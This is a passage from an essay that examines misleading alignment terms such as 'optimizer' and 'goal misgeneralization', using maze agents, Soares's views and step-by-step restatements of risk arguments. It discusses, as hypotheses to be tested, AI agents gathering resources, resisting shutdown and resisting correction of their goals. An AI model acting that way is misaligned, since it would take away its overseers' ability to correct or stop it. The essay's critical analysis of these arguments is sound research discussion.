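Turner also gave some less direct evidence. He estimated that he had wasted about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, because of "word games". That is good evidence that the words misled at least one capable researcher, but it doesn't show that the main arguments for risk make the mistakes he made.

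### Who gets confused, and what would help

One commenter thought "optimizer", "mesa optimization" and "utility" were among the worst terms, and would have added "goal" and "deceptive alignment". But in the commenter's experience, senior safety researchers and people who work with real models were much less confused than newcomers. The commenter suspected this was because much of the recruiting is done by very junior people, who have little time to explain a long argument and so replace some of its steps with a suggestive word.

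That is one person's impression, and nobody in the discussion had surveyed either group. Another participant, whose username is "mesaoptimizer", no longer endorsed that term and was unsure how confused senior researchers were. If some were, this person expected their mistakes to spread because others defer to them. A third participant argued that a field's success depends much more on its best members than on its average ones. That seems right about research, but newcomers and the public often see the shortened arguments first.

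Several people objected to correcting anyone's language. One pointed out that "expectation" in mathematics means a weighted average, and didn't want to add each time that it doesn't mean conscious anticipation. This person thought critics should wait until someone uses a word to reach a bad conclusion, then show the mistake by spelling out what the word means. Turner answered that he usually did wait. He had talked to people and found errors in their reasoning that matched the misleading associations of their words, and only then decided that many of them were confused.

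Spelling out what a word means can also create false confidence. A commenter noted that Turner's replacement for "optimal" refers to an agent's beliefs and expected utility, though we don't know whether a utility function is the right way to describe a neural network or what counts as a belief in one. Similarly, "system trained by reinforcement learning" is a precise replacement for "agent", but it isn't what people were trying to understand when they asked what makes something an agent.

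John Wentworth doubted that definitions help much. He thought most people who try to define "optimization pressure" get it wrong, even if they use the term sensibly in practice, so he recommended asking for a typical example instead. Suppose someone says that unbounded optimization wants to take over the world. When asked for an example, they describe a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and so will try to turn any unused resources into shoes. A sceptic can then ask whether anything like current AI would "want" shoes in this way.

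The example shows where the difficulty is but doesn't remove it, because the word "wants" is still there. For someone following an argument in conversation, knowing where the difficulty is may be enough. The commenter who compared senior researchers with newcomers was less hopeful. In this person's experience, advice to think of examples hadn't worked well, partly because many supposedly concrete examples bring in more suggestive words.

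### A researcher who denies the single objective

The writing of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI risk for many years, is useful for checking whether prominent proponents rely on these words. He has long said that the main difficulty in AI alignment is getting a powerful system to aim at anything at all, rather than choosing the right target. Some readers thought he meant that any practical AI would have a single objective stored in a "goal slot", and that the difficulty was putting the right one there.

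Soares denies this. He expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal, and thinks their behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts over time. But he expects a system to be oriented around a particular goal, at least in its behaviour, by the time it is far more intelligent than people. He also thinks that if a system can force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, it will usually be reasonable to talk as if it were pursuing some objective, however messy it is inside.

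A commenter asked why greater intelligence should settle a system's goals, since humans remain uncertain about theirs. Someone replied by describing a system in which one part makes heavy water on Mondays and Tuesdays and another makes ordinary water for the rest of the week. Each part could make more of what it values if it disabled the other, so one may win, or they may compromise and stop undoing each other's work. The reply resembles Grace's argument about conflicting preferences, and both assume that the parts care about outcomes and can act on the conflict.

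So Soares's argument doesn't require a tidy internal optimizer, and refuting that idea wouldn't refute the argument. But he wrote the clarification because people had misunderstood him. He had used the phrase "diamond maximizer" to pose the problem of building a mind that cleanly pursues one thing, and some people responded with training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. This misunderstanding supports Turner's complaint about the words.

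### A risk argument without "optimizer"

Here is a short argument of the kind that newcomers might hear, far more compressed than the numbered argument from the 2019 paper:

1. Training has optimized the agent to get reward, and it does so very well.
2. The agent is therefore an optimizer.
3. An optimizer pursues its objective in new situations too.
4. Its objective may not be the one its developers intended.
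5. Extra resources and running time help with almost any objective.
6. The agent will therefore gather resources and resist being switched off.

The table restates each step for the red-door agent, without "optimizer" or "objective".

| Step | Restated for the red-door agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient descent changed the weights until the agent reliably reached red doors | Still holds |
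| 2 | The network compares possible routes by a score and takes the best | Only the word supported it |
| 3 | In mazes with blue doors, the network will compare routes by the same score and act on the result | Needs a new premise |
| 4 | The agent may go to red objects that aren't doors | Still holds |
| 5 | With more time and supplies, the agent would do better by its own score | Needs a new premise |
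| 6 | The agent will try to get supplies and avoid being switched off | Needs a new premise |

In step 1, gradient descent optimized the network's weights, while in step 2 the network itself is supposed to optimize routes. A network that follows the wall until it sees red could easily satisfy step 1 without comparing any routes. Step 2 therefore needs a separate argument, which the short version makes easy to forget. Hubinger and colleagues argued for it with their toy model, and the Sokoban research suggests that something like it is sometimes true.

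Step 3 holds only if the network's search controls what it does in unfamiliar mazes. This is worth checking because the chess network apparently overrides its own look-ahead on some puzzles. Step 4 still holds because networks that seek doors and networks that seek red things earn the same reward in training.

Step 5 depends on what the score covers. Suppose the network scores a route as training did, giving 1 for reaching the target, multiplied by 0.9 for each step. A red key five steps away is worth about 0.59. A battery that would keep the agent running for another hundred mazes requires a three-step detour, which would reduce the key's value to about 0.43, so the agent skips the battery. If the score instead counted every red object the agent would reach in all future mazes, the battery would be well worth the detour. Both agents are optimizers in the 2019 sense, so we can't predict from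 that word alone whether an agent will go for the battery.

The left-shoe example states the missing premise explicitly, since its AI wants "as many as possible" with no time limit. Step 6 also requires the agent to predict what a battery or an off switch would do, and to be able to affect them. The red-door agent can only walk around a maze. Someone could make a serious case that these premises hold for a system that plans over days and can rent its own computers, but the evidence would have to come from studying that system.

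An argument that uses "utility maximizer" loses more when the term is removed. Suppose someone argues that an agent never accepts an avoidable loss, so it maximizes utility, so it will want more of whatever it values. Without the term, the middle step is that some function ranks the agent's actual choices highest. By Shah's construction, this is true even of an agent that stands still forever. The conclusion that the agent will want more of something doesn't follow until someone says what the function depends on, and why.

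### The same test for "goal misgeneralization"

The newer term was meant to avoid assumptions about search, but people can build a similar argument on it:

1. The agent's goal misgeneralized, because it skilfully reached red keys when its developers wanted it to go to blue doors.
2. Its goal is therefore to reach red things.
3. As it becomes more capable, it will pursue that goal more effectively.
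4. It will therefore resist attempts to correct its goal.

| Step | Restated without "goal" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In these tests the agent skilfully reached red keys, and a little training would have taught it to reach blue doors | Still holds, if researchers checked both parts |
| 2 | It will also go to red objects in other new mazes | Needs a new premise |
| 3 | Training that makes it better at finding its way will get it to red objects faster | Needs a new premise |
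| 4 | It will act to prevent training that would send it to blue doors | Only the word supported it |

This argument has a stronger start than the other one because testers can repeat what step 1 describes. But it depends on both parts of Shah and colleagues' definition. Watching the agent walk to the key would not show that it could easily learn to reach blue doors.

Step 2 requires tests varied enough to rule out other explanations. "Goal" was a reasonable first description for the agents that had learned to use a single colour channel and for the coin agent that walked through the wall, but it led to the wrong prediction about the next test.

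Step 3 assumes that more training would improve the agent's navigation without changing what attracts it. This would be plausible for an agent like PlaNet, which has a separate reward model. In a network without that separation, the same update could change both. Even a few blue doors in the extra training might make the agent go to doors more often.

For step 4 to happen, the agent would have to know that developers might retrain it, predict what that would change and choose its moves accordingly. The definition of goal misgeneralization requires none of this, but the word "goal" makes the step sound natural because people often defend their goals. The definition even gives some reason to expect correction to work in the mazes researchers tested. Under it, the agent is capable of reaching blue doors only if a little training or a suitable prompt would quickly get it to do so.

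"Misgeneralization" is also misleading, because it sounds as though the network learned the right goal and then misapplied it. An agent that goes to red keys has made a mistake only by the standard of what its developers wanted, not by any standard that training applied.

The newer term may also be easier to misread in one respect, because it uses the familiar word "goal". Readers may assume that the network has foresight and determination without noticing that nobody has argued for either. Someone who meets "mesa-optimizer" for the first time, by contrast, has to look it up and will find a definition that mentions search.
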